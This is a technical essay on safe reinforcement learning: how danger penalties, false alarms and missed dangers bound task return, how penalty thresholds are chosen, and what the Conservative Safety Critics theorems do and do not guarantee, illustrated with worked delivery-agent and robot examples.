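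The training data don't come from π̂ either. The agent needs F̂ before it can learn π̂, so the labeled states come from earlier policies. In their appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term for this, assuming that each new version of the danger model is trained on states visited by the previous policy. With γ_plan = γ, the term is λ times the total difference between how often the old and new policies visit each state. If 1% of the visits move from one group of states to another, the difference is 0.01 in each group, so at λ = 40 the term is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. Half of this would be enough, since only the states that the agent now visits more often can add to the error. Even with the term halved, a shift of 2.5% of the visits adds 1 to the bound.

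The algorithm also departs from the appendix's assumption because its danger and safe buffers hold states from all earlier policies. Splitting each batch equally between the two buffers has a limited effect on the error rate. If a policy spends 99% of its steps in safe states, those states carry about twice as much weight in use as in training, so the error at most doubles. However, this calculation assumes that the states in each buffer resemble the states of the same kind that the final policy visits, which may not be true of states reached by a poor early policy.

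The equal split is a bigger problem when F̂ gives a probability, as it does in intrinsic fear. Suppose 1% of stored states are dangerous. Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states multiplies the predicted odds of danger by 99. A state with a true danger probability of 0.1% then gets an output of about 9%, and at λ = 40 its penalty is 3.6, more than the agent can earn in any step. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 corrects this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* draws 80% of each batch from the unsafe states, which on its own would inflate the odds of failure four times as much as an equal split.

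### Calibration also depends on the policy

Several recent papers use conformal prediction to limit the errors of a learned warning system. The method uses separate examples to set the alarm threshold so that the system misses at most a chosen share of new cases. This guarantee holds if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for how much the guarantee weakens when the distribution of failure states shifts. If the distribution shifts by t, measured in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event), the limit on the miss rate rises by up to about 2t − t². A 5% shift could therefore raise a 5% limit to almost 15%. Only changes in where failures happen count, so starting a robot farther from the obstacles may not weaken the guarantee.

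The difficulty is knowing t. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional problems and that this has held back practical use. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges such a mismatch in its own method. The system switches between an ordinary controller and a safe one, and may do so differently in use than when the calibration data were collected.

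A danger penalty makes the mismatch hard to avoid because it is meant to change where the agent goes. A warning system that doesn't change the policy can at least be calibrated on data from that policy.

### A bound that needs no labels

For task return, there is no need to know how accurate the danger model is. The inequality that allows any policy as the reference never used the fact that F was exact. Let a(π) be the alarm rate of a policy, meaning the average output of F̂ along its path. Since π̂ maximizes η(π) − λ·a(π), every policy π satisfies

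η(π) − η(π̂) ≤ λ · [a(π) − a(π̂)] ≤ λ · a(π)

The true danger zone no longer appears. If F̂ gives only 0 or 1, the alarm rate is

a(π) = ε(π) − missed(π) + false(π)

where missed(π) and false(π) are the shares of all steps with a missed danger and with a false alarm. When the reference policy is safe, all its alarms are false, and the false alarms alone set the bound. When the reference does enter the danger zone, missed dangers actually make the bound smaller. Combining Theorems 1 and 2 instead adds the missed dangers on the trained policy's path to the bound, which is necessary for penalized return but not for task return.

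One can estimate a(π) by freezing the danger model, running the reference policy and averaging the model's outputs, without deciding which alarms were false. Suppose F̂ outputs zero throughout 120 independent episodes of equal length. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of all such episodes would contain an alarm. Even at λ = 40, the loss relative to this reference is then below 1, and 1,200 episodes without an alarm lower that limit to 0.1. The model's complexity doesn't matter, because the bound requires only a(π), which the test measures.

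As before, any shortfall in training adds to the bound and must be measured under the same frozen model. The test episodes must also be new, because the danger model's alarm rate could be misleadingly low on episodes used to train it.

### False alarms on the delivery routes

Suppose the delivery agent's danger model detects every real danger but also flags 5% of safe steps while the agent is moving. It never flags an agent that is standing still. The long route then has an alarm rate of 5%. The short route has real alarms on 10% of its steps and false ones on 5% of the remaining 90%, which makes 14.5% in all. The penalized returns are

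- short route: 1.0 − 0.145λ
- long route: 0.8 − 0.05λ
- standing still: 0

The agent switches to the long route at λ ≈ 2.1, a slightly higher value than with an exact model. Above λ = 16, the penalty from false alarms exceeds the long route's return, so the agent stands still. In the table, every loss and bound is relative to the short route. The last column adds the long route's shortfall of 0.2 to its penalty.

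| λ | Agent takes | Real loss | Bound using the short route as π | Bound using the long route as π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short route | 0 | 0.145 | 0.25 |
| 3 | long route | 0.2 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 10 | long route | 0.2 | 1.45 | 0.7 |
| 16 | long route or standing still | 0.2 or 1.0 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| 40 | standing still | 1.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

With an exact model, the long route guaranteed a loss of at most 0.2 at every λ. A false alarm rate of 5% removes that guarantee. At λ = 16, the bound of 1.0 equals the actual loss if the agent breaks the tie by standing still, so no tighter bound can be derived from the same two numbers at that λ.

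The agent stops because only moving triggers false alarms. If the model also flagged 5% of the steps spent standing still, standing still would have a penalized return of −0.05λ, and the long route would have a higher one at every λ. As with unavoidable danger, the shared alarms cancel out, so a danger model that overestimates danger equally everywhere doesn't reduce task return, as long as the agent can't avoid the penalties by ending the episode early.

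Real danger models tend to exaggerate danger more in some situations than in others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* includes a run in which a four-legged robot walks over rough ground. One version of the paper's safety critic predicts the next state with a standard simulation model. Under strong disturbances, the predicted safety value fell to about 0.5 while the value in the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1, and the safety filter changed the robot's actions unnecessarily. A penalty based on such a critic would discourage walking on rough ground even where it was safe.

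### What missed dangers cost

The penalty gives less protection when the danger model misses dangers. Suppose the model raises no false alarms but misses half the dangerous steps on the short route. The alarm rate there falls from 10% to 5%, and the agent switches to the long route at λ = 4 instead of λ = 2. If the model misses all the dangerous steps there, the agent stays on the short route however large λ is.

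The same inequality limits the trained policy's danger visitation. Every dangerous step either sets off an alarm or is a missed danger, so for any reference policy π

ε(π̂) ≤ a(π) + [η(π̂) − η(π)]/λ + missed(π̂)

In the delivery example with no false alarms, let the reference policy π be the long route and let λ = 40. The reference policy has an alarm rate of 0, and no policy earns over 0.2 more than it does. The fraction of steps the trained agent spends in danger is therefore at most 0.5% plus the fraction that are dangerous but missed by the model. Raising λ shrinks the 0.5% term but does not affect the missed dangers.

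Those misses have to be counted on the path the trained policy takes, where they may be more common than in the test data. Training steers the policy toward unpenalized reward, including reward from dangers the model misses. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a related effect in critics that predict future safety costs. When an agent is violating its constraint, the update selects the next action with the lowest estimated cost. This favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates, so rewarding actions that break the constraint can appear safe.

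### Trading misses for false alarms

Designers often respond by making the danger model pessimistic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics and judges safety by their average estimate plus a multiple of their disagreement, which it acknowledges leaves fewer policies to choose from. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that the scores from common safety critics don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe, which can make policies too cautious and reduce performance. In robot failure detection, *SAFECAST* (2026) considers aggressive flagging the most relevant setting for safety-critical use, since a robot may not recover from a missed failure.

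The robot-dog experiments give a rough sense of the tradeoff. They compared the pessimistic critic with a predictor modeled on SafeFall, an earlier fall-detection system. The tests applied strong disturbances to robots on flat ground and on rough ground, which was absent from the critic's training.

| Predictor and terrain | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic critic, flat | 8.0% | 7.4% |
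| SafeFall-style predictor, flat | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Pessimistic critic, rough | 17.6% | 6.1% |
| SafeFall-style predictor, rough | 24.8% | 1.3% |

The pessimistic critic missed about half as many failures on flat ground as the other predictor but raised more than four times as many false alarms. If a safe reference policy had these false alarm rates on all its steps, the bound on its lost return at λ = 1 would be 0.074 with the pessimistic critic and 0.016 with the other predictor. These bounds are only rough, because the error rates cover only the last five steps of each episode and are too low to be consistent with the reported accuracy of about 62% for both predictors on flat ground.

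Keswani and colleagues measured higher false-alarm rates, from 9.2% to 32.4% of steps. If a safe reference policy had these rates, the bound would be between 0.05 and 0.16 at λ = 0.5, the penalty that Lipton and colleagues used on Atari games, and between 3.7 and 13 at λ = 40. Keswani and colleagues use their critic to filter actions, and their agent takes a rejected action only when the critic rejects all 16 candidates. A reference policy that ignores the critic would probably set off more alarms than their agent did, so its alarm rate would have to be measured separately.

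## Choosing the size of the penalty

The bound λε grows in proportion to λ, so on its own it seems to favor a small penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that any penalty above a finite threshold gives the best safe policy, and that raising it further does no harm. The two results are compatible because the penalty in *Safe Value Functions* falls only on failure itself, and the reference policy is the best safe policy instead of the best policy of all.

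### States from which failure is still avoidable

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop. The car is already outside the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

Massiani and colleagues call a policy safe if it avoids failure from every state in the kernel. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that an agent outside the kernel fails within a fixed number of steps, T. An agent that fails receives a single penalty, P, and the episode ends, whereas λ applies on every dangerous step.

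### The threshold formula

The agent stays inside the kernel if the best possible result of leaving is worse than the worst possible result of staying. Outside the kernel, it can collect reward for at most T + 1 steps, counting the failure step, and then the penalty arrives. Comparing the two results gives the threshold:

P* = [R_out · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

- R_out is the highest reward for a step outside the kernel. The fraction after it adds up T + 1 discounted steps.
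- R_leave is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. Their difference limits what the agent can gain on the step where it leaves. That step comes one step before the others, hence the division by γ.
- V_min is the total discounted return of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the kernel.
- Dividing by γᵀ makes up for the discounting of a penalty that arrives T steps late.

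Any penalty P above P* is large enough. A smaller penalty may also be enough, because the formula for P* combines several worst cases that need not occur together.

The figures in the table are for rewards between 0 and 1, with each of the three R terms at its worst value. In the third column, V_min is 0. In the last column, the best safe policy averages a reward of at least 0.8 per step from every state in the kernel.

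| γ | Steps to failure, T | P* if V_min = 0 | P* if the safe average is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 2.0 | no penalty needed |
| 0.99 | 5 | 7.2 | no penalty needed |
| 0.99 | 100 | 177 | no penalty needed |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.1 | no penalty needed |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.8 | no penalty needed |
| 0.9 | 100 | 418,000 | 117,000 |

The last column is mostly empty because failure ends the episode, and an agent that can safely earn a discounted total of 80 would lose too much by failing. The exception is an agent that discounts heavily and whose failure is far off. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away is discounted to less than a thirty-thousandth of its size, so it has to be enormous to change what the agent does.

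Thomas and colleagues derive a similar threshold. Their agent pays C on every step after failure, forever, and they require

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where H is the longest time to failure and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. Their proof counts the H steps from the unsafe action, although they define H from the state which that action leads to, so the exponent should be H + 1. To compare C with P, divide it by 1 − γ. After the correction, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the total is exactly 1 less than P* in the third column. The difference arises because Massiani and colleagues' formula allows for one more reward, on the failure step itself.

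### Why a large penalty can be harmless

An exact penalty can't push the task return below that of a policy that never incurs it. If the penalty applies only to failure, the best safe policy never incurs it, so the trained policy's task return is at least as high as the best safe policy's at every P. The trained policy may get a higher return by failing when P is below the threshold, but above the threshold it is also safe, so its return can't be higher and the two are equal.

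When P is above the threshold, the task return lost relative to the best policy overall is the return given up to meet the safety requirement. This loss doesn't depend on P, so a bound proportional to P remains correct but becomes looser as P grows.

The argument fails when the penalty covers a danger zone, because such a zone usually includes states from which the agent can still recover. A perfectly safe policy is penalized for passing through those states, so a large enough λ can make the agent stand still, as it can with false alarms.

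Ideally, the danger zone would contain exactly the states outside the kernel. Safe policies would still incur no penalty, and if the episode ended on entry, T would drop to 0 and the threshold to about 2. Massiani and colleagues similarly advise penalizing the first hopeless state when one leads to another. However, designers seldom know exactly which states the kernel contains.

The assumption of a fixed T can also be wrong. In many smooth models of motion, an agent just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, and the formula then gives no finite threshold. Massiani and colleagues attribute this more to a flaw in such models than to how real machines behave. For example, a common model of two-legged walking implies that a robot may take infinitely many steps before it falls. But computations and experience with real robots suggest that if a robot can avoid falling at all, it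 can stop within two steps.

### Rewards that raise the threshold

In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot loses 1 unit of reward per second while it drives along a shelf to the far end, where the losses stop. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 unit per second as it falls, until it breaks. The drive from the near edge to the far end takes 5 seconds and the fall takes 1. Without discounting, the drive returns -5 and the fall returns 1 before the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 6 to make the drive the better choice.

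Discounting can raise or lower this threshold. Let τ be the time in seconds over which the weight of future rewards falls to about 37%. At τ = 0.2 the threshold is 59, because the robot gives the crash very little weight. At τ = 1.5 it is 4.2. For larger τ it rises back toward 6 because the losses on the long drive count for more, so a more far-sighted agent can need a larger penalty.

Their second example is a simulated satellite with a thruster that pushes it toward or away from a planet. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With γ = 0.6 per one-second step, Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest whole-number penalty that makes the agent safe from every state in the kernel:

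- With a reward of 1 at the target point, where the satellite can stay at rest, and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough.
- With a reward of 1 anywhere near the target distance, whatever the speed, the penalty has to be 111. A satellite that is moving too fast to save still collects reward as it passes through.
- With a cost of 1 for moving fast, plus a cost for using the thruster, the penalty has to be 136. Some recoverable satellites need an expensive maneuver, and failing is cheaper unless the penalty is large.

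The rewards in the second case never exceed 1, so a penalty of 10 might seem large enough but be far too small. Adding rewards for safe states, or negative rewards for states outside the kernel, doesn't raise the threshold. Changing the task reward in these ways may therefore be easier than increasing the penalty.

### No penalty reliably buys a fixed amount of risk

The harmlessness of large penalties depends on a risk budget of exactly zero. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses once between staying safe for no reward and failing for a reward. The discount factor is 0.1 and the budget limits the discounted probability of failure to 0.01, so the best permitted policy fails with probability 0.1. Under a penalty P, failing with probability θ is worth

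0.1 · θ · (1 − 0.1P)

The agent always fails if P is below 10 and never fails if P is above 10. At P = 10, every θ is worth the same, so training may produce the right policy, one that always fails, or anything in between.

The delivery agent has the same problem if its designers allow it to spend 5% of its steps in danger. The best permitted policy takes the short route on half its trips and has a task return of 0.9. At λ = 2, this mixture scores the same as always taking either route. At any other λ, always taking one of the routes scores better, so the agent either exceeds the 5% limit or gives up 0.1 of task return.

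### Charging only for the excess

Exact-penalty methods avoid this by charging a policy only for the amount by which it exceeds its budget:

maximize η(π) − κ · max(0, danger visitation − budget)

With a 5% budget and κ = 3, the delivery agent receives no penalty for spending up to 5% of its steps in danger. Each further percentage point adds 0.02 to its task return but incurs a penalty of 0.03, so the agent spends exactly 5% of its steps in danger. A larger κ gives the same policy.

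κ has to exceed the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best task return rises as the budget loosens. Here it is 0.02 per percentage point, or 2. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that any κ above the multiplier gives the same solutions as the constraint, provided that the return is a concave function of whatever training adjusts, the cost is a convex one, and some policy stays strictly within the budget. A neural network's return is generally not a concave function of its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover deep reinforcement learning directly. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) also requires the penalty to be strictly above the multiplier. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows the two to be equal, which isn't quite enough. At κ = 2, every danger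 visitation from 5% to 10% gives the delivery agent the same score.

The sharp corner at the budget is essential because, as Belouadah and colleagues point out, a smooth penalty such as the squared excess generally matches the constraint only as its coefficient goes to infinity. With that penalty, the delivery agent exceeds its budget by 1/κ, which is one percentage point at κ = 100.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, change the other side of the corner. Their method, IP3O, also pays the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit, to stop training from becoming unstable near it. For an excess x below zero, the charge is

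η · α · (exp(x/α) − 1)

where η is here their penalty factor, not a return, and α sets how large the bonus can grow. Their first theorem allows any penalty factor at or above the largest multiplier and concludes that training leads to a solution of the constrained problem. But the bonus can make the agent stop short of its budget. With α = 0.1 and a penalty factor of 3, the delivery agent's best choice is to spend about 1% of its steps in danger instead of 5%, for a task return of 0.82 instead of 0.9. With a factor of 10 it never takes the short route. So a larger penalty does reduce the return here, even with exact learning.

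Hazra and colleagues' second theorem bounds the error from the bonus and from the approximations made in training. Every term that involves the safety cost is multiplied by the penalty factor, so doubling the factor doubles that part of the bound. They also warn that excessive incentives for safety can produce a policy that never reaches its goal.

All these methods penalize a policy based on its average, which the agent can't observe on a single step, so the gradient combines an estimate of the excess with an estimate of how the excess changes with the policy. According to *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), this biases the gradient, and earlier methods needed extra samples or other corrections to control the bias.

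### When outcomes depend on chance

To deter an action that raises the probability of failure by q, the penalty must exceed the agent's gain from that action divided by q. An action that gains 1 and adds a 0.1% chance of failure needs a penalty above 1,000.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build a formula on this ratio. They study tasks without discounting that always end, either in a goal or in an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible, even when that probability isn't zero. Their "Minmax penalty" is the reward to give at unsafe states. Its size is

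(R_max − R_min) · D/C

or the size of the lowest ordinary reward, if that reward is lower still. D is the expected length of an episode under the slowest policy from the worst starting state, counting only policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely, measured from the starting state where it matters most. A less safe policy gains at most about D times the range of rewards, and it fails more often by at least C, so any larger penalty outweighs the gain. With rewards between 0 and 1 and D = 100, the penalty is 100 when C = 1 and 10,000 when C = 0.01.

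The minimum in the definition of C should leave out pairs of different policies that are equally safe, such as two safe routes to the same goal. As written, the definition includes these pairs, which makes C zero whenever one exists. *ROSARL* also incorrectly claims in its theorem that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards. Even a tiny penalty is enough if the rewards never favor unsafe behavior, as with the satellite that earns reward only at its target.

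D and C are hard to measure, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues, in *ROSARL*, set the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep this rule, which adds no settings to tune. The rule leaves out the division by C. *ROSARL* relies instead on the penalty growing each time the agent fails by accident, because failures lower the estimated values. But the growth may not stop when it should. A state that always leads straight to failure has a value of minus the penalty, so each time the agent's estimate reaches that value, the gap and the penalty grow by the highest value. If the highest value is positive and the agent keeps visiting such states, the penalty keeps rising.

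Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to stochastic environments. It divides actions into those with a lifetime failure risk below some level p and those that lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The formula requires qγᴴ > p, but they also remark that q can't exceed p, in which case no penalty qualifies. The extension works only if there is a clear gap between safe and dangerous actions. Suppose safe actions carry a risk below 1% and all others lead to failure within 5 steps at least half the time. At γ = 0.99, the required penalty, as a discounted total, is then about 113, compared with 6 in the deterministic case. It is much larger because an agent that survives a dangerous action may go on to earn up to 100.

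When outcomes depend on chance but some policy is still certain to avoid failure, the trained agent earns at least as much as the best such policy, just as in the deterministic case. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result for a filter that replaces an action only if that action might take the agent out of the largest set of certainly safe states. With enough training, the filtered agent matches the return of the best safe policy, even when the dynamics are random.

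Massiani and colleagues expect failure penalties to reduce task return when no state is certainly safe. Suppose a rescue robot has two routes, worth 100 and 50 per trip, with failure probabilities of 1.0% and 0.9%. If the penalty exceeds 50,000, the robot takes the safer route, giving up half its task return to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That loss is unnecessary if its designers would have accepted a 1% risk.

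### Large penalties make learning noisy

The results on harmless penalties apply to exactly optimal policies, but training relies on samples. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a driving policy that has an accident with probability p per episode. Its total reward is −r in episodes with an accident and between −1 and 1 in all others. Accidents lower the average by pr, so r must be much larger than 1/p for them to outweigh the other rewards. The variance of the total reward is then roughly pr², which is larger than r.

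With an accident probability of p = 0.0001 per episode and a penalty of r = 100,000, the variance of the return is about a million. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 100 million episodes, compared with 100 if there were no accidents. Policy-gradient estimates also have high variance, because they multiply each episode's total reward by the change that would make its actions more likely. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline then becomes just as hard to estimate. The agent also needs 1/p episodes, on average, to see an accident. The paper concludes that safety limits belong outside the learned part of the system. In its design, the learned policy chooses what to aim for, such as a speed or a lane, and an ordinary planner finds a path that obeys fixed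 safety rules.

Penalizing entry into a danger zone reduces this noise. If agents enter the zone in 100 times as many episodes as they have accidents, a penalty one hundredth the size gives the same expected penalty with one hundredth of the variance. But careful policies that pass through the zone are now penalized too, and λε bounds this loss.

In the exact theory, a larger penalty lowers the values of states outside the viability kernel and leaves those inside unchanged. A neural network that estimates both may also lower the values of some states inside. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees a safe and optimal policy in that case, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Experiments also suggest that too large a penalty slows learning. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty led to fewer safety violations but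 slower growth in reward. In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties left the agent unsafe and large ones slowed convergence.

### Setting λ in practice

If some policy is certain to avoid failure and the penalty applies only to failure, P* is a starting point for the size of the penalty. To calculate it, the designer needs the range of rewards, the longest time between losing control and failing, and a lower limit on what a safe policy can earn. A modest margin above P* is enough. If P* is in the thousands, raising γ or penalizing an earlier state from which failure is already certain is usually better than using such a large penalty.

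λ has both a lower and an upper limit when it multiplies the output of a danger model. The agent prefers a safe policy to a risky one only if λ exceeds the difference in their task returns divided by the difference in their alarm rates. λ must also be no greater than L divided by the safe policy's alarm rate to guarantee a return loss of at most L relative to the safe policy.

For the delivery agent whose model flags 5% of safe steps, the lower limit on λ is 0.2/0.095, or about 2.1. If its designers accept a loss of up to 0.2 relative to the long route, the upper limit is 0.2/0.05 = 4, so λ = 3 satisfies both. If the model flagged 10% of safe steps, the lower limit would be about 2.2 and the upper limit 2. No λ would satisfy both, so the designers would have to improve the danger model or accept a larger possible loss.

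Experimenters often choose the penalty by trying powers of ten. Thomas and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for one of their comparison methods, which penalizes the reward according to a safety critic. They chose 10 for three simulated robots and 1 for the fourth. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its comparison agents. Values spaced this widely can all fall outside the useful range, as they would for the delivery agent.

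λ is probably too small if the agent keeps having catastrophes while earning more than any known safe policy, or if raising λ still reduces catastrophes. Another sign is that the agent assigns a higher value to some states just before a catastrophe than to states from which it could continue safely.

λ may be too large if catastrophes had already stopped at a lower value and task return falls as λ rises. Widely different results from repeated training runs point the same way. To find the cause of a low task return, designers can freeze the danger model and compare the trained agent's penalized return with that of a known safe policy. If the agent's is lower, training has failed to find a policy that it should prefer, and a smaller or more gradually introduced penalty may help. If the agent's is higher, training has done its job and the penalty itself is discouraging safe behavior. More training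 won't fix that, but a lower λ or fewer false alarms might.

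## What the guarantee for conservative safety critics says about return

Designers who set a failure budget can let training determine λ, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do in their method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC). They conclude that the safety constraint doesn't severely slow the agent's progress toward the best task return. However, the theorem behind that conclusion doesn't seem to imply it. A theorem from another paper gives a similar result, but only for an agent that knows its risk exactly.

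### How the critic comes to overestimate risk

In CSC, Q(s, a) is the safety critic's estimate of risk, not of return. Ordinary training would fit Q to a target, which is 1 if the action led straight to failure and otherwise γ times the average estimate for the next state. CSC adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α · (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)])

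The second term pushes estimates up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions in the stored data. α sets the strength of the push. If Q is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the loss is smallest when

Q(s, a) = target + α · (p/q − 1)

where p is the probability that the current policy takes the action in that state, and q is the action's share of the stored data for that state. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the added amount is never negative, so the critic overestimates risk. But the increase applies only to actions that the policy now takes more often than they appear in the data. Actions that have become rarer get a lower estimate, and nothing changes if the policy matches the data.

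Bharadhwaj and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their experiments. In the tabular version, this adds 0.005 to the estimated risk of an action whose probability has risen 1% above its share of the data. That increase is large compared with the threshold the action has to pass.

### The threshold for a single action

Before acting, the agent compares the critic's estimate with

threshold = (1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

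The recent failure rate is the share of episodes that ended in failure during the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of χ = 0.03, the thresholds are:

| Recent failure rate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 2% | 0.0001 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 5% | −0.0002 |

A probability can't be negative, so at a failure rate of 3% only an action with an estimated risk of exactly zero passes, and above 3% none does. CSC starts at 3%, because the algorithm sets the failure rate to χ before the first round. After that, a single failure in a round of 33 episodes or fewer pushes the rate above 3%.

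Even the largest threshold is much stricter than the budget. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of episodes, usually early on. This is well within the 3% budget, but an exact critic would rate the policy's average first action at nearly 1%, more than 30 times the threshold. The added 0.005 in the earlier example is about 17 times the threshold, so the filter tends to reject the actions that the policy has begun to favor. The limit of 100 draws keeps the agent moving, but the agent may act much more cautiously than the policy being trained.

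### Updating the policy and the multiplier

After each round, CSC looks for a new policy with a higher task return that meets two conditions. Its choices must stay close to the old policy's, with an average KL divergence of at most δ, which was 0.01 in the experiments. Its predicted failure probability must also stay within the budget:

old failure rate + E[Â]/(1 − γ) ≤ χ

Â is the estimated risk advantage of an action, or how much riskier the action is than the old policy's average choice in the same state. Â is averaged over states the old policy visits and actions the new policy takes.

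The action threshold comes from this inequality. If an action's whole estimated risk is below the threshold, so is its risk advantage. But the inequality is a much weaker requirement. A new policy identical to the old one has an average risk advantage of zero, so it satisfies the inequality whenever the old policy was within budget, even if the filter rejects most of its actions. If the critic overestimates the risk of every action in a state by the same amount, the policy update doesn't change, but the filter may reject them all.

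To enforce the condition on failures, CSC subtracts the risk advantage, weighted by a multiplier λ, from the task advantage. The printed update for λ has the wrong sign, since it lowers λ when the predicted failure probability exceeds χ. The sign is presumably a misprint, because the update contradicts the objective from which the paper derives it.

### The theorem on failures

Theorem 1 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues limits the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability,

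P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γM/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic exaggerates the risk advantage. M is the largest average risk advantage in any state, for which the paper uses the upper limit 2.

At the experiments' settings, the last term is 2,800. Δ would have to exceed 28 to cancel it, but a critic with estimates between 0 and 1 can't overestimate an advantage by more than 2. The limit on Δ is even lower for an update that meets the critic's condition. Such an update has an average estimated risk advantage of at most 0.0003, and its true risk advantage can't be lower than minus the old policy's failure probability. If the old policy fails in 3% of episodes, Δ is therefore at most about 0.03. The theorem's upper bound on a probability is then about 2,800, which is uninformative because no probability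 can exceed 1.

The paper also gives a formula for the α that would produce enough exaggeration. If successive policies differ by the full KL limit and sampling error is negligible, α must be about 1,400, but the experiments used 0.5. CSC had fewer failures than the methods it was compared with, but this theorem can't explain why.

### The theorem on return

Theorem 2 concerns the total discounted task return V. After T policy updates, with high probability,

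V* − V_T ≤ log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K · (λ₀ + … + λ_T₋₁)/(ηT)

K = (1 − χ) + (1 − 2Δ/(1 − γ)) + 2ζ

Here η is the learning rate, not a return. The terms on the right are:

- log|A|/(ηT), the cost of starting from a policy that picks each of the |A| available actions equally often;
- 1/((1 − γ)²T), which limits the total improvement still to come and spreads it over the T updates;
- the average multiplier during training, times K/η, which is the only term that the safety constraint adds.

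The first two terms come from *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), which analyzes training without a constraint. With γ = 0.99, η = 1, four actions and 10,000 updates, the two terms add up to about 1 out of a possible 100, or 0.01 per step. The simulated robots in the CSC experiments choose from a continuous range of actions, which makes |A| infinite. Bharadhwaj and colleagues rely on an extension of the unconstrained theory for such cases.

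### The multiplier term need not vanish

The last term would shrink as 1/T, like the others, if the sum of the multipliers were bounded. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that it is bounded because λ strictly decreases during training, but a decreasing sequence can have an unbounded sum. For example, if λ falls from 2 toward 1 without reaching it, the average stays above 1 however long training lasts. And λ doesn't have to decrease, since with the sign corrected it rises whenever the predicted risk is over budget.

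The average multiplier goes to zero only if λ itself becomes negligible, which happens when loosening the budget would not raise the best return. If the constraint still binds at the optimum, λ should settle near the rate at which the best return rises as the budget loosens.

Suppose allowing one more percentage point of failures would add 0.5 to a total return of at most 100. The multiplier is then 0.5/0.01 = 50. With χ = 0.03, no exaggeration and no sampling error, K is 1.97, so at η = 1 the last term stays near 98.5. The bound is almost vacuous, and more training doesn't tighten it. The claim of a mild slowdown therefore holds only when the safety constraint doesn't end up reducing return.

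### The reference policy has to pass the critic

The paper defines the optimal policy as the best one whose true failure probability is within the budget. To bound the critic's estimate of this policy's risk, the proof applies a lemma about policies that meet the critic's condition, but the optimal policy isn't guaranteed to meet it. The guarantee therefore seems to be relative to the best policy that meets the condition at every update. As with the delivery agent that stands still, such a bound leaves out the return lost to the critic's conservatism, so it can't show that this loss is small.

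The lemma also averages over the wrong states. It uses those that the current policy visits, but the proof needs those that the optimal policy visits. Lipton and colleagues' proof for danger models has a similar gap.

### More exaggeration lowers the bound

Δ enters K with a minus sign, so the bound on lost return is smaller for a critic that exaggerates more. At γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, raising Δ from 0 to 0.01 changes K from 1.97 to −0.03. If K is negative, then with enough updates and a multiplier that stays positive, the trained policy must have a higher return than the reference policy. That is impossible if the critic accepts both policies and the reference has the highest return of any policy the critic accepts.

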